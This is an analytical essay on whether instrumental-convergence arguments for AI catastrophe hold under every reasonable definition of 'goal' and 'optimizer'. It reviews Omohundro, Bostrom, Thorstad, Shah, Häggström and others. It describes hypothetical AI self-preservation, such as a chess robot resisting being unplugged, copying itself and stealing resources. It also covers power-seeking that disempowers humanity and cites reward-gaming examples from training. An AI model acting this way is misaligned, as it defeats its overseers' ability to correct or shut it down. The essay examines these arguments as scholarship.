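# Do arguments for AI catastrophe hold under every reasonable definition of "goal" and "optimizer"?

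## What it would mean for the argument to survive every definition of "goal"

One of the best-known arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be catastrophic for humanity begins with the claim that staying switched on, gathering resources and gaining influence would help a capable system achieve almost any goal. A system far more capable than people might succeed in doing these things, and people would then lose control of their future. Critics object that the argument depends on words such as "goal", "agent" and "optimizer", which its proponents use loosely. One possible reply, the robustness claim, is that the dangerous conclusion follows under every reasonable definition of these words.

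### Goals, means and expected utility

A final goal is something an agent seeks for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it seeks as a means to another goal. If someone saves money to see Japan, the trip is a final goal (or close to one) and the money is an instrumental goal. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), describes an artificial agent, very roughly, as an AI system that has goals in the external world and beliefs about that world, and does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals.

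This description doesn't limit what the final goal can be. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom imagines systems whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate the decimals of pi, or make as many paperclips as possible. His orthogonality thesis holds that a system's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be, so intelligence alone would not give a machine humane goals.

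Economists and decision theorists have an exact definition of pursuing a goal. Each possible outcome has a utility, a number that measures how desirable the agent finds it. To calculate an option's expected utility, the agent multiplies each outcome's utility by the probability that the option leads to it, then adds up the results. An expected utility maximizer always picks an option with the highest expected utility.

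Suppose a chess machine assigns a utility of 1 to winning tonight's game and 0 to not winning it. If it starts playing at once, it has a 60 percent chance of winning, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. If it first takes over a second computer, its chance of winning rises to 80 percent and its expected utility to 0.8, so it takes the computer. The utilities depend only on whether the machine wins, so the second computer is an instrumental goal, useful only because it raises the odds of winning. The same reasoning applies to the off switch. If the machine lets its owner turn it off before the game, its expected utility is 0, and any option with some chance of winning has a higher expected utility.

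As Tarsney points out, an agent that maximizes expected utility could have any final goals, because it could rank outcomes in any order. But expected utility maximization is still a substantial assumption about how the agent pursues those goals.

The everyday word "optimizer" is much looser and covers anything that searches a range of options for one that does well by some standard, such as a navigation app comparing routes or an accountant looking for deductions. An expected utility maximizer is a very strict case because it applies a single fixed scoring to everything it might do, while the accountant stops looking for deductions when the workday ends.

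### Instrumental convergence

One of the two standard sources for the idea that many different goals call for the same few means is *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. It argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" would show certain drives, meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript, applies the argument to a robot that plays chess. Unless its designers are very careful, the robot will resist attempts to unplug it, try to copy itself onto other machines and try to steal resources. Being switched off is a very bad outcome by the robot's own scoring, because it would play no more chess. Space, time, matter and free energy help with almost any goal, and the robot has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. "I don't care what the goal is", Omohundro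 told the audience. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) reduces the argument to the claim that if your goal is to play good chess, and you play none when you are off, then you should try to stay on.

Bostrom worded the idea more carefully and gave it its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. Attaining any of several things "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many different final goals and in many kinds of circumstance, so Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. People don't feel a drive to file a tax return, for example, even though filing one helps them with many of their goals.

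The thesis has qualifications. The argument for self-preservation assumes that the agent's final goal extends some way into the future. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence. An agent that can't easily gather resources, or that has rivals as strong as itself, may find that expanding isn't worthwhile. But an agent with a modest goal may not behave modestly. Bostrom considers an expected utility maximizer whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to recheck that there are 32 and that they meet the specification, as long as no other action had higher expected utility.

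Neither author said much about power. Tarsney recounts that later writers grouped survival, resources, information and the rest under the heading of power, because each helps an agent get what it wants. The argument for catastrophe needs further premises, and Tarsney identifies two. The first is that developers will find it hard to be confident, before they deploy a system, that they have trained the tendency to seek power out of it. The second is that a system with superhuman abilities that valued power as a means would put humanity at catastrophic risk.

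Omohundro and Bostrom both claim great generality for their arguments, but both keep the meaning of "having a goal" fixed. Omohundro's argument is meant to apply whether engineers build the system from neural networks or from theorem provers. Bostrom lets the final goal range from making paperclips to calculating pi, but these are different goals in the same sense of the word. Omohundro also expected self-improving systems to become more alike, representing their goals as utility functions and behaving approximately like the rational agents of economics. The claim that the argument holds under every reasonable definition of "goal" requires more than either of them argued for, because the conclusion has to hold when the sense of "goal" changes as well as when the goal changes.

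Whether Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to guard its off switch depends on what "goal" means. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post by Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems, objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only inside the program's search space, the tree of moves and replies it examines. If the goal is a result in the world, such as winning many games over the coming years, the off switch threatens it. But if the goal is checkmate somewhere in the tree, the program has no reason to guard an off switch, because no branch of the tree contains one.

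### Vague words and their sharpenings

A million grains of sand piled together make a heap, but one grain does not. Removing a single grain never seems to turn a heap into something that is not a heap, yet removing grains one at a time eventually leaves only one. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox. Between the clear heaps and the clear non-heaps are borderline cases, which counting the grains again would not settle, because the difficulty is with the word "heap". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, philosophers largely agree that a word is vague because it has borderline cases.

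"Goal-directed" also has borderline cases. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace lists gaps in the standard argument that AI threatens humanity's existence. She calls goal-directedness a vague concept and gives the example of a range of thermostats, from an ordinary one, to one that controls the windows intelligently, to one that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a vast mining empire. The last one plainly has a goal, but it is much harder to say where in the range goals begin.

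In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), the philosopher Kit Fine gives an account of when a sentence containing a vague word is true. He considers every admissible way of making the word completely precise, here called a sharpening. A sharpening must respect the word's clear cases but can settle borderline ones either way. Every sharpening of "bald" must count Yul Brynner as bald and Mick Jagger as not bald, but Herbert, who is losing his hair, can fall on either side. Very roughly, a vague sentence is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every sharpening, and neither if the sharpenings disagree. So "Yul Brynner is bald" is true, "Mick Jagger is bald" is false, and "Herbert is bald" is neither.

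One of Fine's examples is a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are each neither true nor false, but "the blob is pink or red" is true, because the blob falls on one side of the line wherever one draws it. As Fine puts it, "truth is secured if it does not turn upon what one means." The example requires the definitions of the two words to change together, so that widening "pink" narrows "red". "Goal" and "optimizer" are linked in a similar way if an optimizer is something that pursues a goal well.

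The rival definitions of "goal" may be separate meanings, like those of "bank", rather than different cut-offs on one scale, as with "heap". This makes little difference to the test, because Fine also counts an ambiguous sentence as true if it is true on each of its meanings.

Philosophers call this view supervaluationism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Michael Tye objects that a sentence is not already true just because it would be true however it was made precise. Fine has since proposed a different approach to vagueness. But the robustness claim does not depend on this theory of truth. If a danger is real on every reasonable reading of a warning, that is reason enough to act on the warning, whether or not the warning itself counts as true.

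### The robustness claim as an argument

Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. "Goal" and "optimizer" are vague. Each has more than one reasonable sharpening.
2. On every reasonable sharpening, a sufficiently capable AI system that has a goal, or is an optimizer, will tend to seek power to a dangerous degree.
3. So the danger does not depend on which sharpening one picks, and the vagueness of the words is no objection to the case for it.

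The definitions that researchers now use are good evidence for the first premise. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines agency by behaviour: a system has it if it consistently steers outcomes toward particular targets despite obstacles, whether or not it "wants" anything. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) defines a goal-directed agent as one that prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. That excludes a language model trained only to reproduce the patterns of human text, though further training on instructions and human feedback typically makes such a model goal-directed. Grace names utility maximization as one well-defined possibility. A chess program arguably fits all of these definitions, at least within the game. An ordinary thermostat arguably meets the behavioural definition, because it holds its temperature against a draught, but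 it is nowhere near maximizing expected utility over everything it might affect. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds problems with definitions based on behaviour and with those based on a system's inner workings, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

The dispute is over the second premise. Grace rejects the idea behind it, which she puts as a question: "If one is inclined toward outcome O in any plausible sense", does one not have an interest in anything that might help to bring O about? The phrase "in any plausible sense" means nearly the same as Fine's "every admissible sharpening". Although the idea sounds close to a truism, Grace answers "No", because a system can tend to produce an outcome in many circumstances without taking every good opportunity to produce it. She largely accepts the inference for utility maximizers.

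Premise 2 covers every reasonable sharpening, so it is false if power-seeking fails to follow on even one of them. That would leave the case for danger unproven, but it would not refute it. Like "a hundred grains make a heap", the case would be true on some sharpenings and not on others.

Achille Varzi's *Supervaluationism and Its Logics* (2007) distinguishes a "global" standard from a "local" one for checking arguments with vague words. An argument is globally valid if its conclusion is true on all sharpenings whenever its premises are true on all sharpenings. It is locally valid if, on each sharpening, the conclusion is true whenever the premises are. The local standard suits this case better, because "This system has a goal" may well be true on a loose sharpening and false on a strict one. The global standard gives no guidance about such a system, since the premise isn't true on all sharpenings.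 Under the local standard, we can still ask, for each sense in which the system does have a goal, whether power-seeking follows.

If the robustness claim is true, nobody needs to define "goal" before worrying. A developer or a regulator could take any capable system that has goals in some reasonable sense and expect the same pressure toward power. If the claim is false, the case for catastrophe depends on what kind of system people build, which is partly their choice. Tarsney observes that language models are not particularly agentic on their own but become parts of agentic systems once developers connect them to software that carries out the models' plans. If the claim is false, people would also have to find out which sort of goal a given system has, and whether training and commercial demand tend to produce the dangerous sort. David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*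 (2026), notes that many existing arguments assume that artificial agents are well modelled as having and optimizing goals, often in something like the expected-utility sense.

### The steps of the test

1. State the conclusion exactly, separating three claims that Thorstad distinguishes (that certain means would help with most goals, that agents would pursue those means, and that they would do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity), and keep each word to one meaning from premises to conclusion.
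2. Decide which definitions of "goal" and "optimizer" count as reasonable, before seeing how the argument fares under them.
3. Try the argument on agents that maximize expected utility.
4. Try it on agents that maximize reward, the numerical score that some training methods use, and on the rules of behaviour that training actually produces.
5. Try it on systems that "want" things only in the sense that they reliably steer toward them.
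6. Try it on agents whose goals are short-term, incomplete or hedged with constraints.
7. Try it on systems that have no single objective, and ask whether training would give them one.
8. Compare the results, and see which of the three claims holds under every definition.

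## Stating the conclusion and keeping one meaning throughout

The warning that AI systems will seek power can mean that power would be useful to them, that they would try to get it, or that they would try to get enough of it to end human control permanently. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the third. Anyone who says the argument holds under every reasonable definition of "goal" therefore needs to state exactly which conclusion they mean, and to keep the same definition throughout each version of the argument.

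### Useful, sought, and sought to a catastrophic degree

Thorstad starts from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument, which has six premises about the years up to 2070. By then it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and there will be strong incentives to do so. Aligned agents, roughly those with goals that suit people, will be much harder to build than misaligned agents that still look attractive to deploy. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over humans in high-impact ways, and this will grow until humanity is fully disempowered. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

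Instrumental convergence supports two of these premises. If power helps with many different goals, misaligned agents will have a reason to seek it. Alignment will also be hard, because developers will struggle to find useful goals that power does not help with.

Bostrom inferred that agents would pursue certain means from the fact that the means would be useful to them. Thorstad treats the two halves of this inference as separate claims and adds a stronger one:

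- Goal Realization: several things would increase the chances of an agent's final goal coming about, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue several things of this kind.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if successful, would disempower humanity permanently and catastrophically.

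Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, and so would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it. Goal Realization is about what would help achieve a single goal, considered on its own. Goal Pursuit is about agents, and an agent with several goals may not be willing to sacrifice the rest for one of them. To infer Goal Pursuit from Goal Realization, we need to know what else the agent cares about and how much.

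A utility function can include the welfare of other people. An expected utility maximizer that assigns a large enough negative utility to robbing banks won't rob them, however useful the money would be. Some AI systems might have only one goal, or might not care about anything that a robbery would harm, but this is an extra premise about them that doesn't follow from expected utility maximization.

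The step to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit depends on how much power the agent wants. Most people pursue some money, and Thorstad gives his own monthly salary as an example. Far fewer would rob a bank, and almost nobody seeks total and permanent control over humanity. People expect to fail at that, but most also find the prospect unappealing. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger before the battery dies pursues a means of staying in operation without threatening anyone.

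Writers often define instrumental convergence as Goal Realization alone. Thorstad finds such definitions in recent work by Adam Bales and colleagues, by Leonard Dung, and by Richard Ngo and Bales. A reader can accept instrumental convergence in that sense, and so accept that power is useful, without accepting any claim about what AI systems will do. The robustness claim is about seeking power to a dangerous degree, so it needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

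Each of the three claims covers a wide range of goals or agents but allows exceptions. An AI system whose only goal was to be shut down would have no reason to resist shutdown, but this would not refute the claim that most agents would resist. The robustness claim covers every reasonable definition, so a single reasonable definition under which the arguments fail would refute it.

### What it takes to promote a goal

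Even Goal Realization is incomplete, because "increase the chances" needs a comparison. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the case for dangerous AI depends on what it means for an action to promote a goal, and that the leading accounts of promotion do not support it. On the usual view, I have an instrumental reason to open my umbrella if doing so promotes one of my goals, such as staying dry. A natural explanation is that opening it makes staying dry more likely, but this leaves the baseline for comparison unspecified.

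The baseline could be the chance of success if the agent does nothing. Sharadin imagines Artie, who has applied for a job at Princeton and will get it as long as Artie does nothing more. Doing nothing can't raise the chance of getting the job above what it would be if Artie did nothing, so on this baseline it doesn't promote Artie's goal, even though it is the only way to get the job.

Another candidate for the baseline is the chance of success just before the agent acts. Artie gets the job and now wants tenure. There is an 88 percent chance that Artie will publish regularly, a 10 percent chance of publishing sporadically and a 2 percent chance of never publishing. The chances of tenure in the three cases are 95 percent, 75 percent and 0.1 percent. Before Artie chooses, the chance of tenure is 0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001, or about 91 percent. Publishing sporadically would lower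 it to 75 percent, so on this baseline it works against the goal. Sharadin calls this absurd, since someone who wants tenure has at least some reason to publish sporadically.

Sharadin favours solving this by comparing actions with each other. Doing A rather than B promotes a goal if the goal is more likely given A than given B. For example, publishing sporadically rather than never promotes getting tenure, but publishing sporadically rather than regularly does not.

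An argument can become much less frightening once it specifies which options it compares. Sharadin imagines a man called Brett, who would serve almost any goal better by eating human flesh than by eating poison. This gives us no reason to avoid Brett unless we expect him to face that choice. Similarly, acquiring extreme resources would help with almost any goal more than acquiring none, but an AI system will rarely have only those two options. The comparison that matters for judging the danger is between extreme resources and moderate ones, and Sharadin argues that many goals do not favour the extreme. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner store is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. Someone who wants to be middle class would fail if they acquired a vast fortune.

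Bostrom's usual examples are open-ended goals that could always absorb more resources, such as calculating the decimals of pi. Sharadin replies that the argument would then need to show that superintelligent agents are likely to have such goals. Having extreme resources is also different from trying to get them. Trying to get extreme resources is harder than trying to get moderate ones, and it can fail in devastating ways.

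The example of the gum is less convincing for an expected utility maximizer. Like Bostrom's agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips, a maximizer that cares only about the gum would prefer a 99.999 percent chance of getting it to a 99.99 percent chance. If a million dollars made that difference, and the agent could get the money without giving up anything it cared about, it would do so. Sharadin's point about the risks of the attempt is a better reply, because the money adds less than a hundredth of a percentage point to the chance of success, and the risk of a failed grab for power could easily reduce that chance by more. But those risks shrink as the agent becomes more capable, and the argument for catastrophe is about very capable agents.

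On another account of promotion, which does not start from probability, an action promotes a goal if it makes the world fit the goal better. Each grain a sand-counter counts brings the world closer to one in which she has counted them all. Acquiring a fortune doesn't promote a goal in this sense unless the goal itself involves having a fortune. One could object that a fortune might help her finish the count. Sharadin answers that this objection brings back the probabilistic account, along with the need to say what one is comparing the fortune with.

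A version of Goal Realization can therefore support an argument for catastrophe only if it compares seeking extreme power with seeking less power. The claim that power is useful for almost any goal sounds obvious partly because people compare having some power with having none.

### What counts as disempowerment

"Disempowerment" can also mean several things. Thorstad notes that one could separate these meanings and ask whether the most troubling kinds of disempowerment will come about, and credits this criticism to Bales. A city that lets software control its traffic lights has given up some power, but it can take the power back. It has given up more if nobody still knows how to run the lights by hand, and it is in a worse position still if the software works against anyone who tries. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires a loss of power that is permanent and existentially catastrophic, and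 evidence that people are handing more decisions to AI systems is not enough to establish such a loss.

Some arguments for catastrophe do not use the word "goal". One is about gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over their economies, governments and cultures because AI systems do the work that these institutions once needed people for. No AI system has to seek power for this to happen. Companies and governments could replace people one task at a time, each for ordinary competitive reasons, until people had little leverage left. Such arguments may be right or wrong, but they do not depend on the meaning of "goal", so the failure of the robustness claim would not affect them.

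### One meaning from premises to conclusion

Different precise definitions of "goal" can lead to the same conclusion for different reasons. An expected utility maximizer might seek power because it calculates that power would increase expected utility. A system that follows learned habits might seek power because gaining influence was rewarded in training. If both were dangerous, both would support the claim that the conclusion is robust to how "goal" is defined, even though the explanations have little in common.

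The premises "AI systems will have goals" and "things with goals seek power" must use the same sharpening of "goal". On a loose definition, a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room warm. On a strict definition, anything with a goal that reaches into the future has a reason to protect its power supply. Combining the two would imply that thermostats have a reason to protect their power supply. This is equivocation, which means using one word in two senses as though it had only one. Fine's method rules it out because each sharpening fixes the meaning of the word everywhere it appears.

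The same problem can arise with the word "misaligned". Many writers argue that people will soon deploy misaligned AI agents and that misaligned agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad points out that a system which placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, since its goal is not quite the one people would want. It would be no surprise if developers deployed systems misaligned to that degree. But catastrophe requires much worse misalignment, such as an agent that cares far too little about some kinds of human disempowerment, or one that values another goal so highly that a feasible amount of success would outweigh the loss of human control.

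There is good evidence for misalignment in the mild sense. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but in a setting with many keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Neither example comes close to misalignment in the extreme sense, and Thorstad argues that such errors should become less likely as systems grow more capable and train in more varied settings.

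Thorstad also asked the language model GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence trying to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a language model can recognize a terrible plan when somebody describes it, which is relevant to the fear that a machine would misunderstand its instructions. But the refusal is weak evidence about what an agent would do after long training to produce results.

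### A utility function that fits any behaviour

The clearest shift in meaning involves expected utility. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on catastrophic risk from AI, has argued that "sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent". Suppose an agent would pay a penny to swap a banana for an apple, another to swap an apple for a cherry, and another to swap a cherry for a banana. A trader could make all three swaps with it and take three cents, leaving it with the fruit it started with. In coherence arguments, cases like this support the conclusion that a capable agent will act as though it maximizes expected utility. From there, it seems easy to infer that such an agent would be one of the dangerous maximizers that Omohundro and Bostrom described.

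The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects that any behaviour at all maximizes the expectation of some utility function. Take any policy, the rule that determines what a system does in each situation. Let h be a history, meaning everything the system has observed and done so far, and let a be its next action. Now define a utility function:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

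The system earns 1 at every step by following its policy. Any other action would earn 0 at that step.

The construction needs one repair if the system can stop running. Suppose a robot only twitches and its battery lasts three steps. If it twitches at every step, it earns 3 points. If it spends the second step plugging itself into a charger, it loses a point, but it could then twitch for another hundred steps and earn far more. This scoring would therefore give the robot a reason to secure its power supply. The repair is to score whole histories, giving 1 to those that the policy produces and 0 to all others. Plugging itself in would then give the robot a score of 0, whatever it did later. Shah had in mind a system that runs forever, for which either scoring works.

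With the repaired scoring, the robot gains nothing from more power. Three twitches followed by a dead battery earn a score of 1, the maximum. If the robot seized a power station, its score would fall to 0, because its policy does not include seizing power stations.

Critics of the construction have argued that even a twitching robot could be dangerous, because it can't twitch if it breaks down and so might gather resources to keep itself working. Shah agrees that a superintelligent agent trying to twitch as much as possible would be a threat. But a random number generator connected to some motors is not trying to do that. If it breaks down, its behaviour still maximizes a utility function, one that assigns a utility of 1 to its breaking down at that moment. The critics assume that the robot has the goal of twitching in the future, but the construction only describes what the robot does.

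An argument that AI systems will be expected utility maximizers, and that expected utility maximizers are dangerous, may therefore use the term in two senses. One sense covers every possible system, including harmless ones. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* argues more generally that a concept of goal-directedness consistent with any behaviour cannot imply that AI is dangerous, because not all behaviour is dangerous. Richard Ngo, in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), finds Shah broadly correct but thinks the issue is more complicated than Shah suggests. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* also accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound, but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

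One response is to use a narrower definition. The trick works because the utility function can refer to the system's entire history, including its own actions. If we allow only utility functions over states of the world, meaning snapshots at a particular time, we can no longer excuse an agent that pays to go around in circles by supposing that it likes the journey.

Shah accepts that a definition of utility over states of the world would be more interesting, but asks why an AI system should satisfy it. The mathematics of expected utility doesn't determine whether outcomes are states or histories. Someone may legitimately narrow the definition to states, but must then use it in both the premise that AI systems will be utility maximizers and the premise that utility maximizers are dangerous. Shah also doubts that using states alone would be enough, unless they recorded only the coarse features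 of the world that people care about.

Another response is that a randomly twitching robot is not intelligent. Shah replies that a system could in principle understand the world in great detail, and know how to bring about many outcomes, without using that knowledge to choose its actions. He agrees that nobody would build such a system on purpose. But that is a fact about the people who build AI, and coherence theorems don't imply it.

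### Why outcomes would matter to the agent

Yudkowsky later objected that Shah's strange utility functions are possible but irrelevant in practice. A system could conceivably have an overwhelming preference for some particular history of circular trades, but training that grades it on later outcomes would eliminate that preference, because strategies that go around in circles would get poor grades. Evolution has much the same effect on animals, which is why most of them behave as though they had ranked desires.

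A reply to Yudkowsky divides the argument for danger into two parts:

1. Outcomes are what matters to the agent, for some reason that the argument has to supply.
2. If outcomes are what matters to an agent, and the agent is competent enough, it will pursue survival, resources and the other convergent means.

Shah's construction is aimed at people who leave out the first part. An agent that wants only to act at random, without planning ahead, can satisfy its desires perfectly and never seek power. But grading outcomes in training is a good reason to expect the first part to be true. The reply's example is a current method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a system earns reward when an automatic check confirms its result, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. The person replying also expects powerful AI systems to care almost only about outcomes, but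 notes that no theorem guarantees this.

Some of the remaining disagreement is about words. Defenders of Yudkowsky use "coherence arguments" for a wide family of arguments that includes the one about training. Their opponents use the term only for the claim that agents which steer effectively toward outcomes will act like utility maximizers. They treat the claim that developers will train such agents as a separate prediction. That prediction needs its own evidence under either use of the term.

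Suppose a teacher sets up a pretend stock market for a class, and the students don't care how much play money they finish with. They only want to make the prices match their favourite numbers. Anyone who wanted the money could make easy profits, but the students are not making a mistake by their own standards. Coherence arguments would predict this market poorly, because they depend on traders caring about the money. If some ordinary traders joined, the students would soon run out of money. This pressure toward coherence may have a counterpart in AI training, but it only works where something takes resources or influence away from agents that don't seek them.

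*Foom and doom 2 technical alignment is hard* traces several of Yudkowsky's conclusions to an expectation that superintelligent systems will, by default, behave like pure consequentialists, agents that care only about outcomes. A critic of that reading answers that Yudkowsky never quite says this and might accept that a system could care about other things too. The difference matters for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit because training that rewards results gives a system some reason to care about them, but the catastrophe may require that it care about little else. An agent could want to solve a mathematics problem and also want not to deceive anyone, just as Thorstad wants money and also wants to respect the law.

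Shah thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems, and he expects a system with an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time. He does not argue that AI is safe. His construction shows that the danger depends on what people build and how they train it.

### The same charge against "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, claim that the meaning of "intelligence" shifts in a similar way in the standard argument. In their version of the argument, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

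According to Müller and Cannon, the premise about losing control is plausible if "intelligence" means general intelligence, the broad kind that people have, at a much higher level. The orthogonality thesis is plausible if it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. But if each premise is read in the sense that makes it plausible, the argument is invalid because "intelligence" changes meaning between them.

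They consider what follows if both premises are about general intelligence. The orthogonality thesis then becomes doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. A person brought up to care only about counting sand could come to see that this was a strange way to spend a life, and a more intelligent being should be at least as able to see this.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, it is unclear why the system would get out of control. Programs that play Go better than any human are no threat, because they only evaluate positions on the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to reason about the world outside the game and realize that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why a system that can realize this would not also realize that some things matter more than winning at Go.

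Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent paperclip maximizer could think about whether to care about ecosystems instead, but its only standard for comparing the two goals would be the number of paperclips. Switching to ecosystems would usually mean fewer paperclips, so the maximizer would keep its present goal.

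A paperclip maximizer might change its goal under special conditions. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that threatens to destroy the maximizer and every paperclip it can find, but offers to maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the maximizer rewrites its goal to preserving ecosystems. The maximizer would accept, because that leads to more paperclips. All of its reasoning is instrumental, including its reasons for giving up its goal.

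Häggström also distinguishes between being able to consider a thought and being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go player could consider whether killing everyone has negative utility. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, and the killing would not affect the number of wins, the answer is no. The machine would reject the thought because it is false, just as an intelligent person rejects the thought that the moon is made of green cheese. It might also understand that killing everyone breaks the Ten Commandments without this affecting what it does.

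Häggström acknowledges a limit to this answer. If there are objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover, and knowing them would compel an agent to act on them, then we could expect the paperclip maximizer to change its behaviour. Häggström is sceptical of this combination of views but assigns it some probability, and concludes that it lowers the risk without removing it. Even a superintelligence that followed objective morality might not spare humanity. If that morality required as much pleasure as possible in the universe, the superintelligence might have a moral reason to replace human beings with something that produced pleasure more efficiently.

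Häggström gives "intelligence" one meaning, but the answer also depends on a strict definition of "goal". The paperclip maximizer keeps its goal because it judges everything, including a change of goal, by how many paperclips would result. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why such a machine could not come to see that another goal was better. Häggström replied that if it switched for that reason, its goal had never been simply to maximize paperclips, and must have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal.

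He concedes that this reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal such as making paperclips. Another problem is that if we redescribe an agent's goal whenever the agent changes course, no behaviour could count as a change of final goal, just as every behaviour maximizes at least one of Shah's utility functions. The claim that intelligent agents keep their final goals would then be true by definition, and would not help predict whether a particular machine will go on making paperclips.

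## Deciding which definitions of "goal" and "optimizer" count as reasonable

The robustness claim covers every reasonable definition of "goal" and "optimizer", so the result of testing it depends on which definitions count as reasonable. Someone who chose the definitions after seeing which ones lead to power-seeking could get whatever result they wanted.

Ordinary usage does not settle which definitions are reasonable. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds that "agent" still has no standard definition, although computer scientists have used the word since the 1970s. OpenAI defines agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks for their users, while Anthropic defines them as systems in which language models direct their own processes and use of tools. A program that books flights by following a fixed script might be an agent by OpenAI's definition but not by Anthropic's.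 Lassiter and Bent treat goal-directed behaviour as one of five dimensions of being an agent, so a product that its maker calls an agent may be only weakly goal-directed.

### Four tests

Fine's method requires a sharpening to respect a word's clear cases. For "goal" and "optimizer", that requirement and the purpose of the robustness claim suggest four tests of a reasonable definition:

1. It fits the clear cases. People building a house have a goal, and a program that searches for winning chess moves has one, at least within the game.
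2. It leaves out rocks. If everything has a goal, learning that an AI system has one tells us nothing about it.
3. It applies to real systems. Some AI system that exists, or that people could plausibly build, has to meet the definition or come close to it.
4. It does not build danger in. The definition can't mention survival, resources or resistance to being switched off, because the argument is supposed to show that these follow from having a goal.

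Expected utility maximization counts as a reasonable definition, though it barely meets the requirement to apply to real systems. No machine calculates the expected utility of every action it could take, but one could come close enough for the definition to be worth testing.

### Steering and searching

Some definitions depend only on where a system ends up. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from any point in a larger set of starting configurations, even when something disturbs it. For example, a program can find the square root of two by making a guess and repeatedly correcting it. If someone overwrites the guess halfway through, the program still arrives at 1.414, because its next step starts correcting the new number. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such a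 change. A team of builders with a blueprint is similar, because they will rebuild a wall if someone removes it overnight.

A tree is an optimizing system in this sense, since it keeps growing toward its full size after losing a branch. A satellite isn't, because a push puts it into a new orbit and it doesn't tend to return to the old one. A rock on a beach isn't one either, because it stays as it is but doesn't move toward that state from a wide range of others.

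The definition also includes a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley, which is uncomfortably close to a rock. Flint answers that optimization comes in degrees. A barrier across the slope stops the ball, but a robot meant to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over, so the valley with the robot in it can cope with many more kinds of disturbance. Flint also treats goal-directed agents as a narrower class than optimizing systems, and doesn't count the tree as a goal-directed agent. To turn this into a definition of "goal", we would need to require that a system keep heading for its target despite many kinds of obstacles, as the AI researcher Nate Soares does when he defines "wanting" by behaviour.

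Flint's definition applies to a whole system, such as the builders together with their bricks, and often gives no answer about its parts. A person trying to get rich needs a working liver, but it makes little sense to ask whether the liver is the part doing the optimizing. This matters because the argument about AI concerns what one part of the world, the machine, would do to the rest.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer by its internal workings, as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. A planning program qualifies. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't qualify because its designer did the searching. Neural networks that classify images generally don't qualify either.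 The training process searches for a network that makes few errors, but the network it finds doesn't usually search for anything.

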